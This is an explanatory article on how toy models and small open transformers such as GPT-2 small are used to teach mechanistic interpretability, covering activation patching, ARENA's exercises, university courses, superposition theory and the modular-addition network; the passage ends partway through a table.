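# Toy models and small open transformers as teaching material for interpretability

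## The models, the courses and the basic terms

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning in which researchers try to explain how a trained neural network computes its output. A network consists of numbers, its *weights*, and fixed rules for combining them with an input. The intermediate results are its *activations*. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good but produces no explanation of how the network computes them, so researchers have to work that out by examining the trained network's parts.

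The largest language models are too big for a student to analyze in detail, and their owners often keep the weights secret, so teachers use two substitutes. *Toy models* are very small networks, trained or built on artificial data so that people can study their internals completely. *Small open models* are real language models with public weights that run on one ordinary graphics processor (GPU) or less. The usual example is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Because it is still unsettled how much of what students learn on either kind carries over to larger models, it helps to be exact about the terms and about which model each lesson uses.

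### From tokens to logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes a text and computes a probability for every *token* that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words, and GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. The *embedding* is a look-up table with one vector per token, and in GPT-2 small each vector is 768 numbers long. The model adds a second vector for the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the *residual stream*, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

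Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this stream the centre of their account. They treat it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer "reads" from it, by multiplying it with a matrix, and "writes" to it, by adding a vector. Nothing disappears unless a later layer adds the negative of what an earlier one wrote. At the end, then, the stream is a plain sum:

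final stream = token embedding + position embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

An *attention head* moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. At each position, the head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from that position and every earlier one. A better match gets a larger weight, and the weights sum to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the value vectors at those positions, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues point out that the queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what gets moved. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together.

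The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) is the other half of a layer. It processes each position separately. One matrix expands the stream into a wider row of neurons (3,072 in GPT-2 small), a nonlinear function suppresses some of them, and a second matrix returns the result to the stream's width. *Review of language models*, a lecture from Stanford's 2026 interpretability course, estimates that MLPs make up about 70% of a model. They are also the harder half to explain. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis and called the omission a major weakness.

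Last comes the *unembedding*, a matrix with one column per token. The dot product of the final stream with a token's column is that token's score, or *logit*, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. (Real models also rescale the stream before each layer reads it. Most teaching accounts leave that out.)

Every layer writes to the same stream, so one can apply the unembedding partway through the model to see which token ranks highest at that point. This technique is called the logit lens. *Week 1*, the opening tutorial of Northeastern University's 2026 course Neural Mechanics, applies it to the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". The top guess changes from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" and finally to "trumpet". The tutorial warns that this readout does not establish that later layers use the intermediate guess.

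A very small model illustrates the addition. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained transformers on a simplified version of the indirect object identification task. In the original task, the right continuation of "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Adhikari reduced the sentence to a few symbols, drawn from a vocabulary of six names and two markers. The model had a stream of eight dimensions, one attention layer and no MLPs. With one head, it split its probability about evenly between the two names in the prompt, but with two heads it got every case right.

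The reason is visible in the residual stream. One head's output points mostly along the sum of the correct and incorrect names' directions, while the other's points mostly along the correct name's direction minus the incorrect one's. Adding the two outputs roughly cancels the incorrect name, although the second head's output also contains some of the sum. The perfect score doesn't measure performance on unseen sequences, because every training batch contained all 60 possible ones.

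### Features, probes, circuits and interventions

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations. For example, a network might represent "this text is in French" as a direction, with the stream pointing further along it the more French the text is. Whether a network has a given feature has to be tested, and the easiest test is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read the property from the activations. A well-known limit of probes, best illustrated by Othello and chess models, is that they can read information the network doesn't use. Minneker (2026), in the university lecture *Interpretability*, therefore lists distinguishing representational evidence (from probes) from causal evidence (from interventions) among the skills students should acquire.

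A *circuit* is a set of components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery*, a tutorial from David Bau's research group at Northeastern, describes a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads, neurons and embeddings and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is then the subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Northeastern University's *Week 8* gives a stricter definition, in which a circuit must be minimal, meaning that it contains nothing superfluous, and faithful, meaning that it accounts for how the full model behaves. Both requirements come in degrees, so someone has to choose a cut-off.

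Interventions provide the causal evidence. One of them, *ablation*, means removing a component's output, or replacing it with an average, to see what changes. If the behaviour collapses, the component contributed to it. The component may still contribute if nothing changes, because another component may have compensated for its loss.

*Activation patching* is more specific. The experimenter replaces an internal activation with the one from another input and measures the change in output. Northeastern University's *Week 5* explains it with two prompts, a "clean" one ("The capital of France is") and a "corrupted" one ("The capital of Germany is"). The usual yardstick is the *logit difference*, the model's score for one candidate token minus its score for another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four runs come out like this:

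| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Berlin" | Logit difference | Effect restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France prompt | 15.0 | 11.0 | +4.0 | 100% |
| Germany prompt | 10.5 | 13.5 | −3.0 | 0% |
| Germany prompt, stream at the country's name patched in from the France run | 14.2 | 10.9 | +3.3 | 90% |
| Germany prompt, one head's output patched in from the France run | 11.3 | 12.9 | −1.6 | 20% |

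The last column is the distance moved from −3, divided by the full distance of 7. For the single head, that is 1.4 / 7, or 20%. The top prediction alone would not reveal this head's effect, because it is still "Berlin" after the patch. The logit difference also stays the same when both cities' logits rise equally, and it converts directly into relative probability. A difference of 4 makes "Paris" about 55 times as likely as "Berlin" (e⁴ ≈ 55).

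The 90% in the third row is not surprising. Right after the embedding, the two prompts differ only at the country's name, so patching that position restores 100% by construction. It is more informative to find the layer where the percentage starts to fall and patching a later position starts to work instead, because that is where attention has moved the information.

Patching shows that a component matters, but not what it represents. A stricter version of the experiment, called an "interchange intervention", tests a hypothesis about what it represents. Geiger's lecture for the Stanford course, *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, uses the example of a transformer that adds two-digit numbers. The hypothesis is that some part of its activations holds the carry, the 1 that passes to the tens column when the units add up to ten or more. There is a carry in 17 + 25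 but not in 30 + 47, so if the hypothesis is right, copying that part of the activations from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The test is much harder to pass by luck because the experimenter has to specify the wrong answer in advance.

### Four kinds of teaching model

The first kind of model is a toy network trained on artificial data. A standard example must compress five features into two dimensions and has 15 adjustable numbers, few enough to print on a slide. The second kind is a network compiled from a program. Software such as Google DeepMind's Tracr translates a short program directly into transformer weights, with no training. The third is a small transformer trained on a game or an algorithm, such as adding numbers, checking brackets or continuing a game of Othello. The fourth is a small open language model.

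The borders are not sharp. Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only transformers of at most two layers, which are toys in their architecture although they predict ordinary text. Sizes vary enormously, even within a kind:

| Model | Kind | Layers | Width of stream | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adhikari's two-head model | algorithm | 1 | 8 | a few hundred |
| Bau Lab's counting puzzle | algorithm | 2 | 32 | 9,600 |
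| ARENA's bracket classifier | algorithm | 3 | 56 | about 60,000 |
| Modular addition model | algorithm | 1 | 128 | about 0.2 million |
| Othello-GPT | game | 8 | 512 | about 25 million |
| GPT-2 small | language | 12 | 768 | 124 million |
| Pythia family | language | 6 to 36 | 512 to 5,120 | 70 million to 12 billion |
| Llama 3.1-8B | language | 32 | 4,096 | 8 billion |

Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026) is a public challenge to work out how a transformer counts the different symbols in a list of ten. The model is small enough for a reader to account for every weight. According to Enouen's *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, it has a vocabulary of 22 tokens and a 32-dimensional residual stream, so the embedding and unembedding have 22 × 32 = 704 weights each. The two attention layers have four 32 × 32 matrices each, or 8,192 weights together, which brings the total to 9,600.

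The obvious reason to teach with models like these is that they need little memory and computing power. GPT-2 small takes up about half a gigabyte of memory and runs on a laptop. Llama 3.1-8B needs 16 gigabytes for its weights alone, even in a compact number format, and storing activations takes more. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) identifies limited access to models and limited computing power as the two practical obstacles to research on large AI models. To address them, it presents a software library, NNsight, and a shared research service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF).

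Speed matters as much, because interpretability experiments repeat the same run many times. Patching each layer of GPT-2 small at each position of a 15-token prompt takes 12 × 15 = 180 runs. A small model finishes these quickly enough that students still have their hypothesis in mind when they see the result.

The third reason, checkable answers, applies more to some models than to others. The teacher knows the mechanism itself only if the network was compiled or built by hand. To accompany the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Anthropic published exercises in which the learner writes individual weights by hand so that a head carries out a given algorithm. With a transformer trained on a list of numbers, the teacher knows the right output but not how the network arrives at it, and the network may have learned a method nobody thought of. With GPT-2 small, students can only compare their findings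 with someone else's analysis.

Adhikari's toy model solves a version of the indirect object task with two attention heads whose outputs add together. The published account of how GPT-2 small solves the task involves 26 heads in seven classes. Adhikari suggests that broadly trained models may have overly complicated circuits because they have to do many tasks at once. That could be right, but the experiment does not test it, because his models differ from GPT-2 small in size and architecture as well as training data. The experiment does show that a toy model can solve a version of a task without containing a small copy of the larger model's mechanism.

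### ARENA

The best-known set of exercises is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which Callum McDougall created. It is a bootcamp of four to five weeks held in person, and all its material is free online. Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, a learner's account from August, counts eight rounds of the bootcamp so far and five chapters of exercises. The interpretability chapter is the largest, with twelve sets:

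| Group | Sets |
|---|---|
| Foundations | writing a transformer (1.1); introduction to mechanistic interpretability (1.2) |
| Probing and representations | linear probes (1.3.1); function vectors and steering (1.3.2); sparse autoencoders (1.3.3); activation oracles (1.3.4) |
| Circuits | the indirect object task (1.4.1); circuits found with sparse autoencoders (1.4.2) |
| Toy models | bracket classifier (1.5.1); modular addition (1.5.2); Othello-GPT (1.5.3); superposition (1.5.4) |

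The first two sets are the core. Students write a transformer, then examine its attention heads and measure how strongly one head's output feeds into another. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, an online unit built on the same material, uses these two sets as its main resources and marks six others as optional. Kaieda noticed that ARENA's code repository describes everything after the first two sets as optional, but the website does not make this distinction.

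The four toy-model sets cover most of the range described above. The transformer in 1.5.1 decides whether a string of brackets is balanced, the one in 1.5.2 adds numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and the one in 1.5.3 predicts legal moves in Othello. Set 1.5.4 starts from the tiny network with more features than dimensions. No set in the chapter is devoted to compiled networks, and the published schedules of the university courses below don't include them either. This is odd because they are the only models whose algorithms are known in advance.

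ARENA extended the chapter in early 2026 with material that mostly uses larger models. In the exercise set on linear probes, students repeat a study of how language models represent true and false statements, then one on detecting deception. Students also write the code that feeds activations into an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. ARENA also split its long exercise set on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. The half on circuits, 1.4.2, now includes attribution graphs, which map which of these directions influence which others in producing a particular output. Students build these graphs from scratch, including the step that prunes weak connections, before using the ready-made library.

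Hardware still affects which exercises people do. Kaieda ran the superposition set on a CPU at a comfortable speed, and the rest of the chapter so far on a Mac. For 1.3.3, which uses both GPT-2 and Google's larger Gemma models, Kaieda advises learners who are short of memory to keep to the GPT-2 parts or rent a GPU.

ARENA also used to set a monthly puzzle, which was to find the algorithm inside a small trained transformer. Bau Lab took up the format in 2026. Its April puzzle, *Max of List* (2026), offers two models that find the largest number in a list. One has a single attention layer and takes each digit from 0 to 9 as a token. The other has two layers and must first combine tens and units. Both are always right, so their accuracy doesn't reveal their method, and entrants have to argue for their answer in a notebook that others can follow.

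### The university courses

The university course closest to the toy-model tradition is a four-week project at the University of Amsterdam. In *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models*, Carcassi (2025) planned for groups of students to apply different existing tools to the same small model and then compare their findings. One group might use sparse autoencoders, for example, and another activation patching. Carcassi had not yet chosen the model when he wrote the description, but he required that everyone be able to work with it and that its training data come from a small, well-defined world, such as a maze, to give some idea beforehand of what the weights might contain. The comparison is useful because if two groups reach incompatible conclusions about the model, students learn without an answer key that at least one conclusion is wrong or incomplete.

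Saarland University's *Software Project* (2025), which ran in the winter of 2025/26, is organised by method instead. Students spend one session on each of feature visualisation, the logit lens, patching of MLP layers, circuit discovery in attention layers, probing and sparse autoencoders. Each session includes a practical part and homework. Students then do a small project of their own. The published plan contains no model names.

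Stanford first offered CS 221M in spring 2026. More than 200 people applied, and the organisers had to limit numbers because they lacked enough staff, project mentors and computing power. The course begins with five weeks of lectures, most with an interactive notebook. These start with behavioural tests and probes, then move to causal methods, which get the most attention. The causal material covers steering, mediation analysis, the theory behind Geiger's addition example and the design of good pairs of prompts. Four weeks of mostly guest lectures follow. The final project is worth 75% of the grade. Students must reproduce one key figure from a published paper and explain it so that a classmate could follow, according to Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus*. The model a student ends up knowing best therefore depends largely on the paper.

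Northeastern's Neural Mechanics course departs furthest from small models. It puts doctoral students from other fields into teams with computer scientists and a mentor from Bau's group, and each team aims for a publishable paper on how language models encode a concept from a field such as law or biology (Northeastern University, 2026). In week 1, students learn their first interpretability method, the logit lens, on Llama 3.1-8B rather than a toy model. They use a browser tool that runs on NDIF and needs no programming (Bau, 2026, *Week 1*). Teams choose models for their own projects in week 3, and GPT-2 small appears in week 8 as the main case study for circuits.

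A good reason to start with a larger model is that students cannot look for the mechanism of an ability the model lacks. The course's running example is how models process puns, and a small model may never complete "I used to be a banker, but I lost" with "interest", even after several other puns as a hint. In Northeastern University's *Week 0*, the first test of a project's feasibility is whether the team can find a model that shows the phenomenon and whose internals are open to inspection.

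## Superposition in a model with more features than dimensions

ARENA's superposition exercises start with the toy network that compresses five features into two dimensions and then has to reconstruct all five. Students use it to learn about *superposition*, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) designed the network in *Toy Models of Superposition* because single neurons in language models rarely correspond to single features that a person could name. They hypothesized that language models represent more features than they have neurons, so features have to share neurons.

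### The model and its loss

The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each feature is zero with probability S, its *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the input into a hidden vector h with only m dimensions, where m is smaller than n. The same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of constants, the biases. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden space. If its length is close to zero, the network has dropped the feature. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ that the experimenter assigns to each feature:

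L = average over inputs of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Because the experimenter invents the features, the exercise comes with *ground truth*, independent knowledge of what an analysis should recover.

Without the ReLU at the end, the best network keeps the m most important features, gives each its own dimension and drops the rest, no matter how sparse the data are.

### Five features in two dimensions

The interference is easy to calculate by hand. A course page built on ARENA's material, arena-in-12-weeks' *Understanding models trained on small tasks*, skips the training and fixes five arrows of length 1 in a plane, at 72 degrees to each other. The dot product of two such arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for all other pairs. Setting the biases to zero and each active feature to 1 gives these results:

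| Active features | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 | 0.038 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 | 0.038 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 | 0.338 |

When feature 1 is active alone, the largest interference is negative, and ReLU sets it to zero. This reduces the error from 0.30 to 0.038. Giving two features a dimension each and dropping the other three produces an average error of 0.12 (zero for each kept feature and 0.2 for each dropped one), so the overlapping arrows have the lower error only with ReLU.

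When features 1 and 3 are active together, however, the highest output belongs to feature 2, which is absent, and the error is nine times as large. Sparsity determines how often this happens. If each feature is active 5% of the time, 90% of the inputs with any active features have exactly one. If each is active 50% of the time, only 16% of those inputs do.

Elhage and colleagues put the same argument algebraically by sorting the loss according to how many features are active:

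L = (1 − S)ⁿLₙ + … + (1 − S)Sⁿ⁻¹L₁ + SⁿL₀

As S approaches 1, the loss terms for two or more active features shrink much faster than L₁, the term for one. Negative interference does not increase L₁.

A negative bias helps further. With a bias of about −0.45 and arrows lengthened to 1.20, the network would reconstruct a lone feature of value 1 perfectly, although it would understate weaker ones. Trained networks make both changes to a lesser degree.

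To measure how much room a feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its *dimensionality*:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1 and a dropped feature scores 0. In the pentagon, each feature scores 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 1 / 2.5, or two fifths of a dimension. The five scores add up to 2, so together the features use both available dimensions.

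### The classroom exercise

In the exercise itself the arrows are learned. Students train several copies of the network on data of different sparsity and plot the columns of W. On dense data, two arrows stand at right angles and the three less important features have no length. As the data become sparser, features first appear in *antipodal* pairs, pointing in exactly opposite directions, and eventually all five form the pentagon. (A lopsided plot need not mean a bug. Training often gets stuck when there are only two hidden dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues had to fit each model several times and keep the best.)

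The change from one arrangement to another is abrupt, and the smallest case shows why. Suppose a network has one dimension for two equally important features, each active with probability p. It can drop one feature and always output that feature's average, which gives a loss equal to the feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4. Or it can point the two features in opposite directions. This causes error only when both are active, which happens with probability p². The expected squared error is then 1/6 for each feature, so the total loss is p²/3. The antipodal pair has the lower loss when p is below 4/7, or below 0.16 if the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first. The two loss curves cross at the threshold, so the better solution switches from one arrangement to the other.

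Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and it also appears in their trained networks. The calculation makes the border look tidier than it is, because it compares only two arrangements. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly and found that the best weights change smoothly in places. He also found another solution, in which two important and frequently active features point in the same direction and the network confuses them.

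Larger networks show the same pattern with more shapes. With 400 equal features and 30 dimensions, the dimensionalities cluster at 3/4 for features that form a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an antipodal pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism, which is a twisted cube. Elhage and colleagues thought this structure "too elegant to be true" of networks in general and suspected that it was partly peculiar to their model.

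So far, the individual coordinates of the hidden space have no meaning, because rotating all the arrows together leaves their dot products, and therefore the network's outputs, unchanged. The next step of the exercise adds a ReLU to the hidden layer, h = ReLU(Wx). ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the coordinate axes special (a *privileged basis*), so it makes sense to call them neurons. Each neuron responds to one feature when the data is dense, but more neurons respond to several as the data gets sparser.

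Students should know that the hidden ReLU in this version doesn't help the network with its only task, which is to copy its input. Training therefore produces networks that bypass the ReLU. For example, if the hidden layer has biases, training makes them positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where ReLU has no effect.

### Polysemantic neurons and distributed representations

A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is *polysemantic*. Superposition produces such neurons, but so does rotating the feature directions away from the neuron axes. In a network with two neurons, two features can have perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other. Superposition depends on the number of features per dimension, while polysemanticity depends on how the features line up with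 the neurons, so the residual stream can have superposition even though it has no neurons.

In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) says that "distributed representation", an older term from neuroscience, covers two different things, composition and superposition. He borrows an example of 16 objects, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A network could give each object its own neuron. It could instead use eight neurons, one per shape and one per colour, and combine them. Olah calls this *composition*, and it involves no superposition, because every feature still has its own dimension. The network could also use just four neurons and give each object its own pattern of on and off, since 2⁴ = 16. This is the most extreme form of superposition, and it works only if the network never has to represent two objects at once.

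Linear probes can also mislead on these codes. A probe for "red" succeeds on the 16-neuron code by adding up the neurons for the four red objects, even though that network has no feature for red. On the four-neuron code, a linear probe cannot pick out most colours or shapes.

### Computing with more functions than neurons

The networks above store and reconstruct features. Elhage and colleagues also tested whether a network can compute on features that overlap, by training one to output the absolute value of each input. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each feature needs two neurons, so 100 features would need 200, but the network had only 40. On dense data each neuron served one feature, while on sparse data neurons served many features and the network still approximated the function. *Compressed Computation* (2025) objects that the computation in such models is largely trivial. Their hidden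 layer is also narrower than the input, so it is hard to tell how much the network is computing in superposition.

Later papers use a stricter definition, under which a network computes in superposition if it evaluates more nonlinear functions of sparse inputs than it has neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) shows that this is possible by constructing a one-layer network that approximates the logical AND of every pair of its input features, which for 100 features is 4,950 functions. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit) proves that for a broad class of such problems, computing m′ features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ weights. Superposition can therefore greatly reduce the number of neurons needed, but the number of weights must still grow slightly faster than the number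 of features computed.

Hand-built constructions leave open whether training would produce one. The best-known candidate for a trained example is in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), which used it to test a method of splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The network had 100 inputs and 50 neurons, and its target for each input x was x + ReLU(x). The obvious solution assigns one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignores the other 50. The trained network did better than that and seemed to handle all 100. Braun and colleagues suspected, but could not confirm, that this result depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

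Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the network's advantage to a side effect of its design. The network embeds its 100 inputs as random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. Random directions are only nearly perpendicular, so a little of each input leaks into the outputs for the others. This turns the task into computing ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the leaks the neurons have to correct. The correction is linear, and 50 neurons can do a good part of it. In their experiments, the advantage grew with the size of M and vanished when they removed M.

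In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim described a network that passes the test (*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, 2026). (Heimersheim is a co-author of all three papers.) They removed the residual connection and changed the loss from the square of the error to its fourth power, which penalizes large mistakes much more heavily. The network learned all 100 features about equally well with the new loss, whereas with the squared error it again learned half of them perfectly and ignored the rest. The other exponents above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect as the fourth power.

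They also worked out most of the mechanism. Each feature activates a set of five to seven neurons, its "codeword", and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. To check that the choice of neurons identifies the feature, they took the activation values produced by one feature and placed them on another feature's neurons. The network's top output was the other feature every time. A rebuilt network that keeps the codewords but replaces all the weights with three numbers has a loss 1.13 times the original's, while ignoring half the features gives a loss 28 times the original's.

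This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition. The result depends heavily on the loss, since the same network trained on the same data with squared error did not learn to compute in superposition. Language models are trained with a different loss from either of these, so the result does not carry over to them directly. The case that they compute in superposition still rests mostly on argument. *Memorization in LLMs is probably Computation in Superposition*, a short post, points out that GPT-2 can recall many facts about both Michael Jordan and Michael Phelps. Retrieving these facts requires detecting combinations such as "Michael" AND "Jordan", and there are probably more such combinations than the model has neurons.

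### What is now proved about the geometry

Theory has advanced further for representation. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) explains the fractions that Elhage and colleagues had found by experiment. It studies the matrix F = WWᵀ, which stays the same however the features are numbered. Each eigenvalue of F measures how much squared arrow length lies along the corresponding direction of the hidden space.

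Ivanov and colleagues give an example with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. Three arrows of length 1 spread evenly over two dimensions give an eigenvalue of 3/2, and two arrows along one axis give 2. The reciprocals, 2/3 and 1/2, are the features' dimensionalities. The paper proves that if the features use all the available room, as they do in practice in trained toy networks, each one lies entirely within a single eigenspace, a group of directions that share an eigenvalue. Features in different eigenspaces do not interfere with each other. The tetrahedra, triangles and pentagons are then the ways of spreading features evenly within one eigenspace.

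*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how many features can be active before the readout fails. It simplifies the problem by making every feature either 0 or 1 and checking only whether the output shows the right ones as active. For n features in d dimensions, with well-spread directions, the readout almost always succeeds on random inputs with up to about d / log n active features. If it has to succeed on every possible input, the limit drops to about √d, because the interference from some combinations of features all adds up in the same place. Both results hold only up to constant factors.

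In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained networks of different widths on 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow networks represented some features well and dropped the others completely, even though no feature was more useful than another. Above a critical width, every feature had a direction. This width grows roughly as E log(n/E), where n is the total number of features and E is the average number active. Guo and colleagues derived this formula from an approximation that treats the directions as nearly random, and it closely matched their trained networks.

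### Evidence from language models

The simplest evidence for superposition is that GPT-2 small has about 65 tokens in its vocabulary for every dimension of its residual stream. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison for current models, which map up to 256,000 tokens and perhaps millions of concepts into a few thousand dimensions. The token count alone is not conclusive, because a network could build its token vectors from a few hundred shared properties, like the eight neurons for shapes and colours. Older work on word vectors, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite, provides better evidence. It found that the vector for "tie" is approximately a sum of components for its separate meanings, including one for clothing and one for competition results.

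In the absolute-value network, many neurons have a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Elhage and colleagues note that neurons in language models often fit this pattern, with a clear meaning at their strongest activations and a jumble of meanings at weaker ones.

Scaling provides less direct evidence of superposition. If every feature in a model of width m has a direction and the directions are nearly random, the average squared overlap between two directions is about 1/m, so doubling the width should roughly halve the error from interference. Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted this relation, and the toy networks of Guo and colleagues follow it above the critical width. Chen and colleagues cite Liu's work for the view that production language models are in this regime. However, a smooth fall in loss doesn't show that superposition is the cause, because similar curves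 also follow from older theories based on the statistics of the data.

Chen and colleagues also found that when features overlap in their toy model, loss falls roughly as one over training time, whatever the feature frequencies. Without overlap, loss can fall far more slowly, with an exponent of 0.09 instead of 1 in one case. They tested this only on artificial data, with the overlapping directions fixed at random in advance.

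Three of the toy model's assumptions about features are false for language, which limits how far the model applies. The first is that features occur independently. Words and topics often occur together, and Elhage and colleagues found that this changes the geometry. The network places co-occurring features in perpendicular directions where it can. If it can't, it places them side by side, which fits the hand calculation above, where two active neighbours cause no more error than one feature alone. When there is too little room even for this, it merges them into one direction, and an analyst would find a single feature where the data contain two.

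The assumption that all features are equally sparse is also unrealistic. Some features of text are active in every sentence, while others, such as a reference to a little-known person, might occur less than once in a million tokens. Guo and colleagues repeated their experiment with frequencies that fall off as a power law. Frequent features took up more of the space, and the network had to be wider before it represented the rarest ones. The two regimes still appeared when frequencies were moderately unequal. A real model may therefore have no direction for many of its rarest features, and a search for them would fail even with a good method.

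The assumption of one direction per feature causes the most trouble for interpretation. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Ivanov and colleagues use this case to distinguish two reasons why features share dimensions. Some features rarely occur together, so the network saves space by overlapping them, and an analyst would like to undo that overlap. The days of the week share dimensions because they are related, and separating them into seven independent directions would discard the relation.

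A plot of the arrows may not be enough to tell seven unrelated features from a circle that represents the days of the week. Seven equal, unrelated features packed into a plane could also form a regular ring, just as five form a pentagon. But their order around the ring is arbitrary and can change from one training run to the next, while in a circle that represents the week, Monday has to lie between Sunday and Tuesday.

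## The algorithm learned by a network trained on modular addition

Addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Numbers that wrap around like this, as the days of the week do, fit naturally on a circle. In ARENA's exercise on modular addition, students find such circles inside a small transformer and work out how it uses them to add. The exercise follows the analysis in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023).

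### Grokking

The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It reads three tokens (x, y and an equals sign) and gives its answer, z, at the equals sign. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of x and y. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. They also used weight decay, which pulls all the weights slightly towards zero at every training step.

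After about 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data, the network had memorized the training sums. Its loss on the held-out test sums stayed high until about epoch 9,400, then fell steeply as the network came to solve nearly all of them. This delay between memorizing and generalizing is called *grokking*, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022.

Grokking concerns when a network learns a general method, and a network can learn the same method without grokking. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the sums, the network generalized straight away, without grokking, and learned the same algorithm. With 20% or less, it still had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. It also failed to generalize without weight decay or another suitable method of discouraging memorization. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found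 the same wave patterns in the weights of a simpler network. They had trained it on every possible sum modulo 23, which left no test sums and therefore no grokking to observe.

### How the network adds

The network turns each number into an angle. Let w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the *frequency*. The number x sits at angle wx on a circle, and increasing x by 1 moves it k/113 of a full turn. Increasing x by 113 makes exactly k full turns, so numbers that are equal modulo 113 sit at the same point.

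The calculation has three steps. The embedding supplies the coordinates of both numbers, cos(wx), sin(wx), cos(wy) and sin(wy). The attention and MLP layers multiply and combine them according to the angle-addition identities:

cos(w(x + y)) = cos(wx)cos(wy) − sin(wx)sin(wy)

sin(w(x + y)) = sin(wx)cos(wy) + cos(wx)sin(wy)

The output weights contain cos(wz) and sin(wz) for every candidate answer z. Multiplying and adding once more gives each candidate's score at this frequency:

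cos(w(x + y))cos(wz) + sin(w(x + y))sin(wz) = cos(w(x + y − z))

The score is highest, at 1, when z is the right answer.

Multiplication is the difficult step, because most of a transformer only adds. Attention helps because a head multiplies a value vector that depends on x by the weight it gives to x, which depends on both x and y. In Nanda and colleagues' network, two heads produce such products, each mainly at one frequency, and the other two mostly amplify the embeddings.

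At frequency 14, the number 100 is at 44/113 of a turn, because 14 × 100 = 1,400 leaves a remainder of 44 when divided by 113. The number 50 is at 22/113. Adding the two gives 66/113, which is the position of 37, the remainder when 100 + 50 is divided by 113.

One frequency is not enough, however. Eight steps at frequency 14 make 112/113 of a turn, so 45 lands almost on top of 37 and scores 0.998. At frequency 35, 45 lies almost opposite 37. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies, which all agree only on the right answer:

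| Candidate z | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
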